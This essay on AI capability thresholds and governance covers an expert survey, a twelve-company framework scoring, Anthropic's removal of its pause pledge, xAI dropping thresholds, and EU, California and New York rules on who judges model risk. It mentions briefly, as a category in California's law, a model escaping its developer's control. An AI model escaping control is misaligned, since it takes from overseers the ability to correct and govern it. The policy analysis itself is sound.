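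Schuett and colleagues did not ask participants whether thresholds are a good idea. They acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are, and some participants doubted it. When experts discussed the early results in November 2024, several wanted a better explanation of when a threshold makes sense. According to the OECD (2025), they compared a threshold to a speed limit, which is useful because danger rises substantially above a certain speed. If the danger from AI rises gradually with capability, any particular threshold will be partly arbitrary.

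The survey also took place before the first time a company applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. The experts' answers show what they wanted in principle, and some might answer differently after seeing how such decisions went in 2025 and 2026.

### What cost twelve company frameworks marks

Company policies fall well short of what the experts asked for. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria that their organisation, SaferAI, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

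| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A limit on risk that combines probability and size of harm | No company scored above 10% |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate | No company scored above 10% |
| A process for discovering new kinds of risk | No company scored above 10% |
| A clear commitment to halt development if safeguards are inadequate | Four companies scored 50%, the rest 25% or less |
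| A senior executive responsible for risk | Nine companies scored zero |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve scored zero |

Policies also lost marks for vague wording. Many say that a company "may consider" an important step, such as a pause, so nobody can later show that it broke a commitment. The experts' highest priority was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold. They can't do so if the threshold depends on undefined terms such as "meaningful uplift".

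Some of these faults would be easier to fix than others. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall. It would score 75% for governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, compared with a median of 20%. It would score 28% for risk analysis, which covers thresholds and the limits behind them. Low marks for governance therefore mostly reflect choices that companies could change now, while low marks for thresholds partly reflect a lack of good methods.

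The scores measure only what companies promise in these documents, so a careful company that writes little down can score worse than a careless one that promises a lot. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its policy had led people to expect. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, as it helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

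xAI also provides one of the clearest examples of why experts worry about conflicts of interest. A draft of its policy contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final policy, published that August, left the thresholds out. This doesn't prove that the result caused the change. But the company could remove a threshold after building a model that would have crossed it, and no outsider had the power to object.

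### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy had one of the stronger commitments to halt. From the first version in 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

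The argument for the change is that if one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps from a developer that takes fewer precautions. The company that paused may also lose the money and influence it needs to make AI safer. Anthropic's previous policy already contained a version of this argument. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

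That reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. If two leading companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, neither will pause, even if both think the danger is unacceptable and would gladly stop together. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Each company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

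An Anthropic employee defended the new version in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so people who thought the company had bound itself were mistaken. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word. But it also means the old pledge gave little protection in a close race, when pausing is hardest and the pledge would have mattered most.

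OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, so the title of Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), turned out to be too strong. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, while a pledge is meant to bind a company when it would rather continue.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also added a roadmap for the company's safety work, and rules on how to select external reviewers for the Risk Reports and what access to give them. The surveyed experts would probably welcome these additions. Stelling and colleagues scored the previous version, so it isn't clear whether the new one would score higher or lower.

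Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, making five versions in less than five months. The experts strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which the survey defined as updating them periodically to keep up with the technology. Frequent revision fits that view, though Anthropic approves its own changes.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators in the EU, California and New York have built on company frameworks, and they leave developers much of the judgement about whether each of their models is dangerous.

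Once a model passes the training-compute threshold for "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the underlying legal test is whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. That test gets harder to meet as AI improves, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, so over time it will include more models that are no longer among the most advanced. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

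Companies can show they comply with these rules by following the EU's code of practice. Under the code, they choose their own risk tiers and make the first judgement about whether a model's risk is acceptable, but they must submit their framework to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information about general-purpose models, test them itself and impose fines.

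According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), changes to the Act in 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028. The changes also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. These bans resemble red lines because they don't depend on an estimate of how likely the harm is. The changes did not settle how to judge ambiguous test results.

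California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the types listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

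Some companies use much higher figures in their own definitions of the harm they want to prevent.

| Source of the definition | Harm to people | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

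An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California law but fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. California still requires OpenAI to assess the lower level of harm. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the California law in December 2025, the month before it took effect.

These definitions specify how large a harm has to be, but none specifies how likely. The word "material" leaves open whether a one-in-100 or a one-in-10,000 chance is too high, and the experts in the earlier cases disagreed most on this point. Two developers could read the same test result, give different probabilities of catastrophe and both believe they were following the law.

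California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The state can also act against false statements about catastrophic risk. But a company that sets a lenient threshold, publishes it and keeps to it has not violated its framework. The law may encourage companies to write vague policies, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

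| Law | Who judges first whether a model is too dangerous | Who can challenge that judgement | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | The European Commission | In force, with enforcement since August |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer | The state attorney general, mainly over broken promises or false statements | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | State authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

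The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). So through December 2026, only the EU will have an authority that can directly challenge a developer's view of whether a model's risk is acceptable.

### The case for outsiders and the case for developers

The best reason for outsiders to set thresholds is that setting one means deciding how much risk other people should bear. AI developers know more than anyone about their models, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths the public should risk. Participants in the November 2024 discussion separated the level of risk, which researchers can try to measure, from the level that society should tolerate, which is a matter of values. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held another discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where participants warned,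 according to the organisers' summary, that a precise-looking probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

A legal limit could also solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, because a company that had to pause wouldn't fall behind rivals bound by the same rule. However, a national law would leave foreign competitors free to continue.

Developers' main advantage is that they see a model's abilities months before anyone else. They can also change a test as soon as it becomes too easy. Legislators are slower, and they tend to base thresholds on what is easy to measure. One participant in the public consultation warned that a compute threshold set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high would be "decorative".

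An official threshold could also make everyone overlook the same dangers. Participants in the Paris discussion noted that companies already focus on similar risks, and warned against groupthink. Twelve companies experimenting separately have collectively produced better practices than any one of them has adopted.

The newness of AI is a weaker argument for letting developers set thresholds. Some participants in Paris said that AI was too new for the precise limits used in aviation, but others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

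These arguments support dividing the work. A public authority could decide how much harm is tolerable and at what probability, developers could propose capability thresholds and tests based on that limit, and accredited outsiders could check the results. The surveyed experts supported verification by accredited third parties, rating it 1.28 on average. They gave less support to thresholds set by governments and companies together, which averaged −0.03, perhaps because this would leave out academics, civil society and the people most at risk, whose input they wanted.

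Dividing the work doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is ambiguous. A law could put the burden of proof on the company by requiring it to treat its model as dangerous unless an accredited outside evaluator agrees that the tests rule the danger out. The evaluator would have to judge only whether the company had shown enough, not how severe the danger is. This would take the final decision away from the company, which has the strongest interest in it, but it would work only if evaluators had full access to the model and could publish their findings without the company's permission. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI still had to approve what METR published.
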